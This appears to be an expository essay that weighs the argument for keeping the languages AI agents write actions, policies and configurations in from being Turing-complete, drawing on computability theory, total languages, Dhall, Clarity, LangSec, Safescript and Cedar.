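# Should languages for AI systems be barred from Turing completeness?

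## What Turing completeness is and where AI systems use languages

A programming language is Turing-complete if a programmer can write every computable function in it, given unlimited time and memory. A computable function is one whose values a step-by-step procedure can work out. Python, JavaScript and all other widely used general-purpose languages are Turing-complete. Some designers of languages for AI agents, configuration files and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) deliberately leave out Turing completeness and present the omission as a safety guarantee. Their rule, "the ban" for short, is that the languages AI systems use must not be Turing-complete.

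Not everyone accepts that the guarantee follows. In *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, the programmer matklad argues that people now use "not Turing-complete" as shorthand for several useful properties that have little to do with Turing completeness. To judge this dispute, readers need a little computability theory and some idea of where AI systems use such languages.

### Four kinds of language

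An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database, a mailbox or a web browser. The model only produces text. An outer program, the agent loop, repeatedly calls the model, runs the programs or commands it writes and returns the results to it. The language the model writes them in is the agent's action language.

The plainest action languages allow one tool call at a time. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared actions of that sort, in text or in JSON (a notation for structured data), with actions in Python, and reported comparable or better performance with Python for most models. One Python action can apply the same tools to every item on a list, where the other formats need a separate action per item. Companies have since built products on the idea. Engineers at Cloudflare, in Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, turned tools into functions that a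 model calls from TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a similar arrangement for Python. An agent that has to find the sales region with the highest revenue might write this:

```python
regions = ["North", "South", "East", "West", "Central"]
revenue = {}
for region in regions:
    rows = query_sales(region)
    revenue[region] = sum(row["amount"] for row in rows)
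print(max(revenue, key=revenue.get))
```

The program queries the database five times and prints one name. With single tool calls, the model would have to request each region in turn and read every row returned. The savings depend on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens (the units of text a model reads) with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8 percent.

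Other languages, called policy languages, are used to decide whether an action is allowed. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents one that Amazon Web Services uses at scale. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a combination of user, action and resource under stated conditions. Cedar has no general loops, and every evaluation ends. Amazon now checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an agent may apply a bulk discount only for a Platinum-tier customer who orders at least 50 units, and never on limited-edition or seasonal goods. An administrator can also describe a rule in English for a model to translate into Cedar, and automated checks then look for mistakes in the translation.

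Configuration formats describe how to set up a system. An agent's configuration file might list the model, the available tools and a time limit. Some formats hold only values, while others have grown into small languages with variables and functions. The ban on Turing completeness is most familiar in these small languages. As matklad observes, avoiding Turing completeness is a key design goal for many configuration languages.

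Message formats carry requests between programs. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, uses JSON messages. A sample request from the project's July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls a tool named "search" with a single argument, the word "otters". A message like this contains no instructions to repeat anything, so it cannot run forever, though the tool that receives it can be any program.

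### Turing machines and universal interpreters

The theory behind the ban dates from 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing needed an exact account of what a step-by-step procedure is. His answer was an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square. Its current state and the symbol there fix what happens next: it writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a machine consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state s and a transition function

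δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

which is simply the table of rules. Modern versions add a halting state. When the machine reaches it, the machine stops, and whatever is on the tape is the output.

A Turing machine can have as few as two rules. For example, when it reads 0 in state 1, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. When it reads 0 in state 2, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state 1. Starting in state 1 on a tape full of zeros, this machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and never stops.

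Each of Turing's machines has its program built in as a table of rules. Because that table can be written as text, it can be stored on another machine's tape. Turing used this to construct a universal machine. One part of its tape holds the rules of some other machine, and the rest holds a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. The universal machine looks up the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. In this way it can reproduce the behaviour of any Turing machine. The modern counterpart is an interpreter, a program that takes the text of another program and runs it on a given input.

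Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that every computable problem has a Turing machine that computes it. One can therefore show that a language is Turing-complete by writing an interpreter for Turing machines in it, which is a short exercise in Python.

This test also depends on how inputs and outputs are translated between the two systems. If the translation may itself involve unlimited computation, nearly anything passes. *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, an essay on the terminology, illustrates this with the digits of π, where a translator could find any answer, but only by doing all the computation itself. A sensible test therefore allows only simple translation. The essay reserves "universal" for a stricter property that requires no translation: a machine is universal if, for any Turing machine, some string of bits fed in beforehand makes it imitate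 that machine exactly. It uses "Turing-complete" more loosely, for anything that can simulate every computable function. The essay notes that this usage is not entirely standard.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a number is prime is decidable, but the halting problem, whether a given program stops on a given input, is provably undecidable.

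Suppose somebody has written a function `halts(program, data)` that always returns the right answer, True or False. Then anybody can write this:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

Running `contrary` on its own text leads to a contradiction. If it stops, then `halts` returned True, so `contrary` entered the endless loop and did not stop. If it does not stop, then `halts` returned False, so `contrary` skipped the loop and stopped. The function `halts` therefore cannot exist. The proof does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

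Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from stopping to other properties of a program's behaviour. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, which means whether it stops on each input and, if so, with what output. Two programs that compute the same thing therefore either both have such a property or both lack it, even if their code differs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no single procedure can decide whether each program in a Turing-complete language has it.

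For example, no checker can always tell whether a program, such as one written by an AI agent, will ever delete a file. Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that first runs P on x inside a sealed interpreter, where P can't affect anything outside, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P halts on x, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. matklad proves the general theorem with the same construction.

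The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than four kilobytes, or to questions about how a machine does its work. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give an example of the second kind, which they call structural, in asking whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input. This question is decidable because a machine limited to 500 squares has only finitely many possible situations. An observer can run the machine until it stops, uses more than 500 squares, or repeats an earlier situation, which means it will loop forever.

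The other limit matters more for the ban. Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, while people usually care about a particular program. The sales program above loops over a list of five names that nothing in the program alters, so it makes at most five queries. Each query either returns a finite list of rows or fails, because in Anthropic's system a call that gets no reply raises a timeout error after about four minutes. Adding up a finite list takes finitely many steps. So the program stops, whatever the database contains, and it waits for at most about twenty minutes in total. This is a complete proof about a program in a Turing-complete language, and no theorem rules it out.

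It is hard to prove whether some programs halt. For example, a program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture will stop only if the conjecture is false, so proving that it runs forever would prove the conjecture. Few agents have reason to write such a program, and a cautious system can refuse to run one that comes without a proof that it halts.

### Languages with bounded loops

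A total language is one in which every valid program stops on every input. The standard example is LOOP, which the computer scientists Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied in 1967. Its variables hold whole numbers from zero up. A program can set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, add one to a variable, or repeat a block of instructions. The number of repetitions is the value of a variable at the moment the loop starts, and no instruction inside the block can change it. Multiplication looks like this:

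```
Z = 0
LOOP X
    LOOP Y
        Z = Z + 1
    END
END
```

The inner loop adds Y to Z, one at a time, and the outer loop repeats this X times, so Z ends up as X times Y. No LOOP program can run forever. A single instruction takes one step, and a loop repeats its block a fixed, finite number of times, so if the block always stops, the loop does too. The same reasoning applies to loops nested to any depth.

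Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. For practical purposes, a function is primitive recursive if computing it requires only loops whose repetition counts are fixed in advance. Addition, division, sorting and searching a finite list all qualify, as do some functions whose values grow too fast for any computer to write out.

LOOP is nevertheless not Turing-complete. If we number the one-input LOOP programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can define d(n) as one more than the output of program n on input n. Anyone with a LOOP interpreter can compute d, and the computation always ends. But no LOOP program can compute d. If program k did, its output on input k would have to be one more than itself. The same argument applies to every total language whose valid programs a machine can recognise. It also shows that a LOOP interpreter cannot be written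 in LOOP, because it would need only one extra instruction to compute d.

Douglas Hofstadter made the same point in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) with two toy languages. BlooP has only bounded loops and computes the primitive recursive functions. FlooP adds only a loop with no limit on its repetitions, which makes it Turing-complete.

Agents seldom need unbounded loops. Anthropic's documentation shows four patterns for agent programs: looping over a list, stopping at the first success, choosing a tool according to a condition, and filtering results. BlooP's control structures could handle all four. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* includes an exception, in which an agent waits for a deployment notice in the chat program Slack. The natural program checks the channel, sleeps and checks again until the notice arrives, however long that takes. In a bounded-loop language, the agent would have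 to set a maximum number of checks in advance, which is arguably good practice in any language.

### Finite memory

Turing's definition assumes an endless tape and unlimited time, which no device has. It does so to ensure that a function doesn't fail to count as computable merely because a machine is too small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

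A real computer with n bits of memory, cut off from outside input and storage, can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, and from then on it will loop forever. In principle, we can therefore always determine whether such a computer will stop, but for a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory, n is about 69 billion and the check would take far too long. Python is Turing-complete because its definition sets no limit on how much memory a program may use, but strictly speaking, no laptop that runs it is. Since every computer that runs an agent's programs already complies with the ban, the ban can only be a rule about how designers define languages.

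## The argument for a ban

Most people who have argued for such a rule were designing configuration formats, smart contracts or network protocols, and did not have AI in mind. They wanted quite different things from a weaker language.

### Configuration files

Gabriella Gonzalez announced the configuration language Dhall in 2016 on her blog, Haskell for All. Many programmers disliked configuration files that contain functions and variables, because such files tend to become unreadable and may hang or crash. Gonzalez thought almost all of these complaints were really about Turing completeness. In *Dhall*, Gonzalez (2020) recalled that the project began as an academic exercise to test whether people would tolerate programmable configuration files that were not Turing-complete.

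Dhall is a total language, so its evaluator can always finish processing a file and print the result. Gonzalez's announcement includes a deliberately convoluted file about zombies and police officers, which imports two functions from the web and builds and joins several lists. The evaluator reduces it to a record that gives the number of characters, five, and the protagonist, a police officer named Leon. Anyone who can't follow the file can read the record instead. Gonzalez also promised that Dhall programs never crash and that they access the outside world only to fetch other Dhall files. She admitted that somebody could still write a file that takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, though they would be unlikely to do so by accident.

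The first version of the announcement said that Dhall "is not Turing complete, so evaluation always halts". A reader pointed out that this is backwards. A language in which every program halts can't be Turing-complete, but a language whose only instruction is to loop forever isn't Turing-complete either, and none of its programs halt. Gonzalez changed "so" to "because".

Adam Vartanian, a software engineer at Google, made a more general case in Increment's *It doesn’t have to be Turing complete to be useful* (2018). One of his examples is a system that starts Java servers, which needs a memory limit for each server's container and a smaller limit for Java inside it. An engineer would rather compute the second limit from the first than update both by hand. This calculation requires arithmetic but no open-ended loops. He writes that engineers who generate configuration files with a general-purpose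 language sometimes need a major effort to find out why a setting has its value. In a weaker language, a tool could trace the value back to its source.

Vartanian expected restricted languages to use resources more predictably, to be easier to analyse and to discourage people from using them for unrelated jobs. He acknowledged that much of this comes from how designers usually build such languages rather than from the lack of Turing completeness. He gave the same loop-forever example as Gonzalez's reader and noted that a guarantee of finishing in finite time isn't worth much by itself. For real limits on running time, he suggested much more restrictive designs, such as a query language in which each stage may go through the data only a fixed number of times.

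### Smart contracts

Clarity is the smart-contract language of the Stacks blockchain, and its designers wanted to know what a contract would cost before it ran. On Ethereum, another blockchain, users pay for each step of computation in units called gas, and a transaction that exceeds its limit fails. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* describes an Ethereum contract called GovernMental, which had to clear a table of records before it could pay out. The table grew so large that clearing it would have taken more gas than a block of transactions allows, so the payout was stuck. Clarity has no recursion, requires a declared maximum length for every list, and doesn't allow loops over tables that have no maximum size. A tool can therefore estimate the cost of a call in advance, and according to Stacks, a call can never run out of gas halfway.

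Stacks advertises these restrictions by calling Clarity "decidable". The same page correctly explains that decidability is a property of problems and Turing completeness is a property of languages, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies which question is decidable. "What is the maximum amount of computing resources this call can use?" is a good candidate, because the limits on lists and recursion exist to make it answerable. But to answer "Does this contract pay the right person?", a checker would first need a precise statement of who the right person is, which a maximum list length doesn't supply.

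### Language-theoretic security

The most developed theory in this area is language-theoretic security, or LangSec, an approach to computer security that Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out in 2011 in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. To break into a system, an attacker sends a carefully built message that makes the code reading it do something its programmers never intended. In effect the message is a program, and researchers call the accidental computer that runs it a "weird machine". LangSec's remedy is to write a grammar that defines exactly which inputs are valid, and to reject everything else before it reaches the rest of the software.

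The grammar should also be as weak as the job permits. Sassaman and colleagues, whose slogan is "Starve the Turing Beast", regard computing power as a privilege, like access to a file, which designers should grant sparingly. They measure this power by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages, such as fixed-length packet formats, rank lowest and need only a machine with a fixed number of states. Context-free languages allow nesting, as with brackets inside brackets, and need a stack to track what is still open. Context-sensitive languages need still more memory, and languages that only a Turing machine can recognise rank highest.

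LangSec's limit resembles the ban but is much stricter. One of its main worries is that two programs may read the same message differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate, the document by which a website proves its identity, that lists several site names where there should be one. The software library OpenSSL read only the first name, which belonged to the attacker. Internet Explorer also accepted the names of two banks further along, and Firefox accepted any name. To rule out such disagreements, an engineer would want to check whether the two programs' grammars allow exactly the same messages. This question is already undecidable for context-free grammars.

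The standard proof that equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable is a reduction from the halting problem. The run of any Turing machine on a given input can be written out as text, one snapshot after another until it halts, with every other snapshot written backwards so that a stack can compare neighbours. A text that is not a correct record of a halting run has a wrong first snapshot, two neighbours that don't fit together, or a last snapshot in which the machine hasn't halted. A context-free grammar can generate exactly the texts with at least one of these mistakes. If the machine never halts, there are no correct records, so the grammar generates every possible text. An algorithm that could always tell whether this grammar is equivalent to the trivial grammar for "all texts" could therefore solve the halting problem.

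Nothing in this proof requires a Turing-complete input format. A program can check any text against a context-free grammar in a modest amount of time, and it always stops. Where two programs have to agree, LangSec recommends nothing stronger than deterministic context-free languages, which can be parsed from left to right without guessing. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars of this kind allow exactly the same messages. However, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether every message allowed by one is also allowed by the other. The paper also says that most network protocols are already above the context-free level, because one field gives the length of another. JSON, which the Model Context Protocol uses for its messages, is the existing format closest to LangSec's advice.

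LangSec is about data, whereas an AI agent's action is a program that somebody wants to run. *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages*, a set of LangSec slides, connects the two with the motto "Every input is a program". It infers from Rice's theorem that nobody can judge the effects of Turing-complete inputs, and suggests treating regular or context-free input as safe if its syntax is valid. This is a sensible rule for image files or network packets, but a poor one for an agent's commands. An instruction to delete a database has valid syntax even in a language that contains only that instruction, which is about as weak as a language can be.

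### Safescript

Safescript, a small project from 2026, applies the idea to AI agents. According to its documentation, safescript is "not Turing-complete, and that's the whole point". It has no loops, and its parser rejects any function that calls itself, directly or through other functions. Programs can repeat an operation only by applying it to each item of a finite list.

Before a program runs, a tool lists the secrets it reads, the network hosts it contacts and the data it sends to each of them. Suppose an agent uses an add-on that sends a password to the service it belongs to, and an update makes the add-on quietly send the password to evil.io as well. The new host appears in the tool's list, and the build fails if the list no longer matches what the agent's developer declared. Safescript's designer, Uri Valevski, also hopes to save money by running agent code safely without the separate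 container or virtual machine that companies often start for each piece.

### The argument step by step

Valevski (2026), in *Why I Wrote Safescript*, gives nearly the whole argument for a ban in a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. AI models and other untrusted authors write programs faster than people can review them, so a machine has to check each program before it runs.
2. In a Turing-complete language, no machine can decide how an arbitrary program will behave.
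3. In a language that is not Turing-complete, a machine can predict how every program will behave.
4. So the languages that AI systems use must not be Turing-complete.

The first premise is plausible about reviewing. It is less clear that all checking has to happen before a program runs, since a system can also monitor the program while it runs or deny it access to anything valuable.

The second premise is Rice's theorem, and other authors have drawn equally large conclusions from it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI agents, likens predicting whether an agent will take some sensitive action to solving the halting problem, and infers that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand. A workshop talk, *Programming languages shouldn't and needn't be Turing complete* (2020), would extend the ban to practical programming in general. It calls loops and recursion "Turing-traps" and argues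 that application programmers could in principle solve all their problems without Turing completeness. But the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every program. An agent's checker can still approve the programs it can analyze and send the rest back to the model to rewrite.

The third premise is false as stated. Context-free grammars are far from Turing-complete, yet no algorithm can decide in every case whether two of them are equivalent. Safescript's analysis doesn't fully predict behaviour either. Its documentation describes the analysis as "exact, not heuristic", but when a program chooses between two branches, the tool reports the hosts and data flows of both, including those of a branch that never runs. Reporting too much is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the ban. Safescript's list of hosts is reliable because host names must appear as literals in the program, and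 the same rule would work in a language with unlimited loops.

Valevski's argument can be repaired by having designers first decide what they need to know about a program, such as the most resources it could use or where it sends data, and then choose a language in which a tool can find that out. Clarity and Safescript fit this description quite well. Designers may still remove loops, but only if doing so helps a tool find out what they need to know.

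### What critics think people want

Alex Kladov, the programmer who writes as matklad, holds a similar view. He says "not Turing-complete" serves as a "rallying cry" because the full list of properties that people really want is hard to explain.

His list starts with determinism, meaning that the same file always gives the same result. In Python, the expression `id([])` can print a different number each time Python starts, which would cause serious problems in a system that reuses stored results. He also wants the language defined precisely enough that every implementation and version agrees. The language should be pure, so that results don't depend on files or settings on the machine running it. It should be sandboxed, so that a malicious file can't obtain an access token. Some users will also want guarantees about running time, and everybody wants people to write simple programs.

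Most of these properties have little to do with Turing completeness. Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands, is Turing-complete, but its programs can only read input and write output, so they cannot open a file or contact a server. Safescript is not Turing-complete, yet its programs can read the clock, generate random numbers, change stored secrets and send data across the internet. Running time is also a weak argument for the ban, because Kladov proves that any program with even an astronomically long time limit could be rewritten using only bounded loops.

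Security researchers have made similar complaints. In the Hacker News discussion *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* (2020), a researcher who had written a paper on weird machines said that early work in the field had confused the ability to compute any function with the ability to push a program into a state it should never reach, which is what an attacker needs. When readers wondered why Turing completeness should imply insecurity, he replied that it doesn't. Another participant thought it much easier to write a secure Brainfuck interpreter than a program that safely unpacks ZIP files.

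### What defenders reply

Gonzalez, who has probably done more than anyone to advertise the ban, agrees with much of this. In Haskell for All's *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), she writes that the absence of Turing completeness doesn't provide many safety guarantees by itself. She published a Dhall version of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that anyone can use it to stall the interpreter. Her defence is that a designer who wants a total language has to get other things right along the way. Giving up general recursion prevents common mistakes that cause infinite loops. Dhall also needed a strict type system and a ban on arbitrary side effects to keep recursion from getting back in. She treats "not Turing-complete" as a convenient shorthand for all of these.

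This is convincing as a description of Dhall but weaker as a general rule, since Safescript rules out endless loops but still allows plenty of side effects. A buyer would be wrong to infer from "not Turing-complete" that Safescript programs can't overwrite a stored password, although that is true of Dhall programs.

Gonzalez's second defence is that the phrase is a shibboleth, which members of a group use to recognise each other. People who want configuration files to be simple and inert have rallied behind it for historical reasons, and she uses it to tell them that Dhall reflects their values. One Hacker News participant called this marketing to people who hold a misconception about computer science. That seems a little harsh, because a signal can be useful even when its literal meaning is irrelevant. Vartanian makes a related argument about a language's users. If they find that it has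 no general loops, they will probably stop and ask whether they should be using it for this job. Without such a signal, he fears, they will extend the language to neighbouring tasks and ask for new features until it becomes a badly designed general-purpose language.

The ban is also simple. A designer can follow a rule against recursion and unbounded loops without predicting every use of the language, and a reviewer can usually see whether a new feature breaks it. Under a rule like "keep programs easy to understand", people could argue about every feature. Kladov concedes that banning recursion and unbounded loops might help with simplicity by making people look for an easier solution, though he isn't sure. However, one user in the forum thread *Config languages (and Dhall)* liked much of Dhall but complained that its bans on recursion and on comparing pieces of text really limit its power,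 though the ban on comparing text has nothing to do with Turing completeness.

I would not call any of these replies decisive, so to speak, for safety; the one about tools comes nearest.

Dhall's project page, Dhall (2017), credits the restriction with "more powerful tooling". Because evaluation always ends, Dhall's tools can simplify a function before its inputs are supplied. For example, given a function that makes ten copies of an item, the evaluator prints a list with ten placeholders for the item. A defender in the Hacker News discussion argued more generally that guaranteed termination makes it possible to prove other things about programs, and that an analysis has to be possible before it can be practical. This is too strong, as the earlier proof about the Python sales program shows. But a checker that must handle every program in a language is easier to build from scratch if the language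 has no unbounded loops.

### How common the ban is in AI

Proposals to ban Turing completeness from AI systems' languages are rare. Safescript's documentation describes version 0.1.0. Valevski's company, prompt2bot, uses the language for agents' add-ons, and he writes that he doesn't know whether others will adopt it.

A more established company has built something similar. The programme of a 2026 developer conference (Anthropic, 2026) describes a research assistant that writes its plans in a "custom Turing-incomplete programming language". AI Learning's *Trustworthy Agentic Workflows with a Custom DSL*, a lesson based on the conference talk, identifies the company as Elicit and the language as AshPL, a restricted form of Python. Elicit reviews scientific literature for customers such as drug companies, who may have to show a regulator which papers the system read and how it combined them.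 One model writes the plan, and a validator sends it back if it contains forbidden constructs. Once the plan passes, an ordinary interpreter runs it, calling other models for the individual steps.

According to the lesson, the absence of loops ensures that every plan ends and that an auditor can list its steps beforehand. Elicit also wants to be able to change one step without affecting unrelated steps. To do this, it relies on functions without side effects and on stored results, which belong with the purity and determinism on Kladov's list.

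The closest academic counterpart is more moderate. In *Are Agents Just Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) classify agents by their memory. An agent that follows a fixed diagram counts as a finite automaton, one that keeps a stack of nested subtasks as a pushdown automaton, and one that can freely read and rewrite unlimited notes as a Turing machine. They advise developers to choose the weakest class sufficient for the task, which is LangSec's principle applied to agents. Their advice allows Turing-complete agents where a task needs them, and it concerns the design of the whole agent more than the language in which the agent writes its actions.

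*$\lambda_A$* (2026) examined 663 agent configurations from the code-sharing site GitHub and found several ways of ending loops, including a maximum number of iterations in 86 configurations. Anthropic and Cloudflare use Turing-complete languages for writing actions. Amazon uses the loop-free language Cedar, but to decide which actions to allow, not to write them.

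## Whether programs stop

Defenders of the ban mention termination more often than any other benefit. A language whose programs all stop can't be Turing-complete, but barring Turing completeness doesn't guarantee that programs stop. Vartanian's language, whose only instruction is an endless loop, complies with the ban, and none of its programs stop.

A more realistic language has the same problem. Suppose we add an instruction HANG, which does nothing forever, to the bounded-loop language LOOP. If a program in the extended language stops on every input, it never reaches a HANG, so deleting every HANG leaves an ordinary LOOP program that computes the same thing. Among functions that give an answer for every input, the extended language can therefore compute only those that LOOP can, so it is not Turing-complete.

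However, the language no longer guarantees that programs stop, and no tool can restore that guarantee. For any Turing machine M started on a blank tape, one can write a program that, on input n, simulates M for n steps and hangs if M has halted by then. The simulation needs only bounded loops, because the number of steps is fixed before it starts. The program stops on every input exactly when M never halts, so a tool that could always tell which programs in this language stop on every input would solve the halting problem.

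Vartanian's own claim is suitably modest. In Increment, he writes that designers can eliminate endless programs "if you craft your language properly".

### Why a total language is never Turing-complete

There is a quick argument that a total language, one in which every program halts, can't be Turing complete. Some computable functions have no value for some inputs. For instance, an interpreter for Turing machines returns no value when the machine it is running never halts. A total language can't express such a function. But a designer might not mind, since programs that can run forever are the ones they wanted to exclude.

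The diagonal argument that showed LOOP to be incomplete also shows that every total language L whose valid programs a machine can recognise lacks some programs that always stop. Let eval(p, n) be the output of L's program number p on input n, and let d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1. The function d is computable and has a value for every n, but no program k in L can compute it, because eval(k, k) would then equal eval(k, k) + 1. If L can copy a number and add one, it has no program for eval either, because those two steps would turn that program into one for d. Ding and Zhang (2024) give essentially this proof in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* and note that it works for any class of total functions that allows steps like adding one.

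The condition that a machine can recognise valid programs is necessary. Together, the Python programs that stop on every input can compute every computable function that has a value for every input. But they don't form a usable language, because no compiler could always tell which programs belong to it. A designer has to choose a part of this collection that a compiler can recognise. The designer can enlarge the language to include the missing function d, but the enlarged language will lack another function.

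F-omega is a typed, total language, meaning that every program in it stops. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents an interpreter for F-omega written in F-omega itself. Many researchers had taken the diagonal argument to mean that no total language could have such an interpreter. Brown and Palsberg encode each program as data whose type depends on the program's own type, and their interpreter turns the encoding back into the program. The diagonal argument depends on running a program on its own encoding, which F-omega's type rules don't generally allow.

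Whether this is a full interpreter is debatable. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016), the mathematician Andrej Bauer observes that nearly any total language with numbers and pairs can meet Brown and Palsberg's conditions. He built an example for System T, a much weaker language, and admitted that he was abusing the definition. Ding and Zhang instead required an interpreter to accept every program in a single format, check its types and return either a result or an error. The impossibility still holds for this kind of interpreter. AI agents write programs as text, which is a single format, so the original argument applies to those programs.

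A language in which every program stops already satisfies a ban on Turing completeness, but satisfying the ban does not guarantee that programs stop.

### How total languages guarantee termination

The computer scientist David Turner wanted functional programs, which are sets of equations defining functions, to obey the ordinary rules of mathematics. In most languages, even e − e = 0 can fail, because computing e might never end. To fix this, Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a total language, one in which every computation ends. Unlike the ban's advocates, he listed the loss of Turing completeness among its disadvantages.

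His main rule is that a function may call itself only on a part of its argument. The function `size`, which adds up the numbers stored in a tree, satisfies it:

```
size(Empty)                = 0
size(Node(n, left, right)) = n + size(left) + size(right)
```

Both recursive calls are on branches of the tree, and each branch is smaller than the tree it belongs to. Since the tree is finite, the calls eventually reach empty branches and stop. A compiler can confirm this from the source code alone. Programmers call this pattern structural recursion.

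Turner's rule rejects the following function, which raises x to the power n by repeated squaring (n / 2 is rounded down):

```
pow(x, 0) = 1
pow(x, n) = x * pow(x * x, n / 2)    if n is odd
pow(x, n) = pow(x * x, n / 2)        if n is even and above 0
```

For example, pow(3, 5) becomes 3 × pow(9, 2), then 3 × pow(81, 1), then 3 × 81 × pow(6561, 0), which is 243. The function always stops, because halving a positive whole number and rounding down makes it smaller. But Turner's language doesn't allow it. The language defines a positive number as its predecessor plus one, so a function may call itself on n − 1, which counts as part of n, but not on n / 2, which is the result of a division.

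To satisfy the rule, Turner first converts n into a list of binary digits, lowest first, so that 5 becomes [1, 0, 1]:

```
pow1(x, [])         = 1
pow1(x, [1, *rest]) = x * pow1(x * x, rest)
pow1(x, [0, *rest]) = pow1(x * x, rest)
```

This version does the same multiplications, and the compiler accepts it because `rest` is part of the list.

Other languages let programmers supply their own reason why a function stops. The usual method is to name a measure, a whole number calculated from the function's arguments, and prove that every recursive call makes it smaller. A whole number can't keep falling forever without passing zero. For `pow`, the measure is n. Robert Harper's *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) gives an example with a less obvious measure. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, you can keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until one of them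 is zero. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. Neither number shrinks at every step, but their sum does, falling from 20 to 12 to 8 to 4. Fractions would not work as a measure, since they can keep falling without reaching zero, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

Turner also describes a "sledge-hammer" for difficult cases. If a programmer can calculate an upper limit on the number of steps an algorithm needs, they can add an argument that starts at this limit and goes down by one at each call. So a total language can express practically any useful algorithm, though sometimes awkwardly. Turner estimated that about 80 percent of the algorithms he usually wrote already obeyed his rule, and he conjectured that the rest could be rewritten without becoming significantly slower. No LOOP program can compute the fast-growing Ackermann function, but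 it can be written under Turner's rule because his language lets functions take other functions as arguments.

It isn't enough to restrict functions that call themselves by name. Here is a type that Turner forbids, with a function that uses it:

```
type Silly = MakeSilly(a function from Silly to numbers)

f(MakeSilly(g)) = g(MakeSilly(g))
```

Although the definition of `f` doesn't mention `f`, evaluating `f(MakeSilly(f))` never ends, because replacing `g` with `f` gives `f(MakeSilly(f))` again. Gonzalez has this sort of thing in mind when she writes on Haskell for All that Dhall's type system must have "no escape hatches" for general recursion. Files can also create a loop. If one file consists of a reference to a second, and the second refers back to the first, the Dhall interpreter reports a cyclic import and stops.

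### Recursion as a declared effect

A function in a total language is guaranteed to return an answer for every input. Conor McBride, a computer scientist who advocates total programming, thinks its supporters concede too much when they say that a language with this guarantee can't be Turing complete. In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, he calls that a "false confession". Where programmers can't guarantee an answer, he suggests that they make a weaker promise.

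The Collatz conjecture provides a good example. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Huang (2023), in *Free general recursion*, applies McBride's method to a function that counts the triplings along the way:

```
step(1) = 0
step(k) = step(k / 2)         if k is even
step(k) = 1 + step(3*k + 1)   if k is odd and above 1
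```

From 3, the sequence is 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, with two triplings. Nobody knows whether `step` stops for every k. ProofAtlas, a site for AI-assisted mathematics, presents a computer-checked proof from September 2026 that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but describes the full conjecture as open. Nobody has found a decreasing measure for `step`, so a total language must reject the definition as written.

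In McBride's version, `step` returns a description of what to do next instead of calling itself. For 3, the description is "request the value at 10, then add one to it". Producing this description takes only a moment, so the new function is total. Its type declares that it may request recursive calls, just as a type might declare that a program may request to read files. Another part of the system then determines how to handle these requests.

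One option is to give the program a limited amount of fuel and use up one unit for each call. For `step(3)`, seven units are enough to get the answer, but with six the program stops without one. Another option is to return control after each step, so that whoever is running the program can decide whether to continue. Such a program might never finish, but as McBride puts it, it has "promised to obey control-C", the usual keyboard command for stopping a program. If somebody later proves that the program finishes for every input, they can turn it into an ordinary total function. The programming language Idris includes a version of this method in its library as *Data.Recursion.Free*.

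Fuel also partly substitutes for the interpreters that total languages lack. Greg Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* presents a System T program that simplifies other System T programs as far as its fuel allows.

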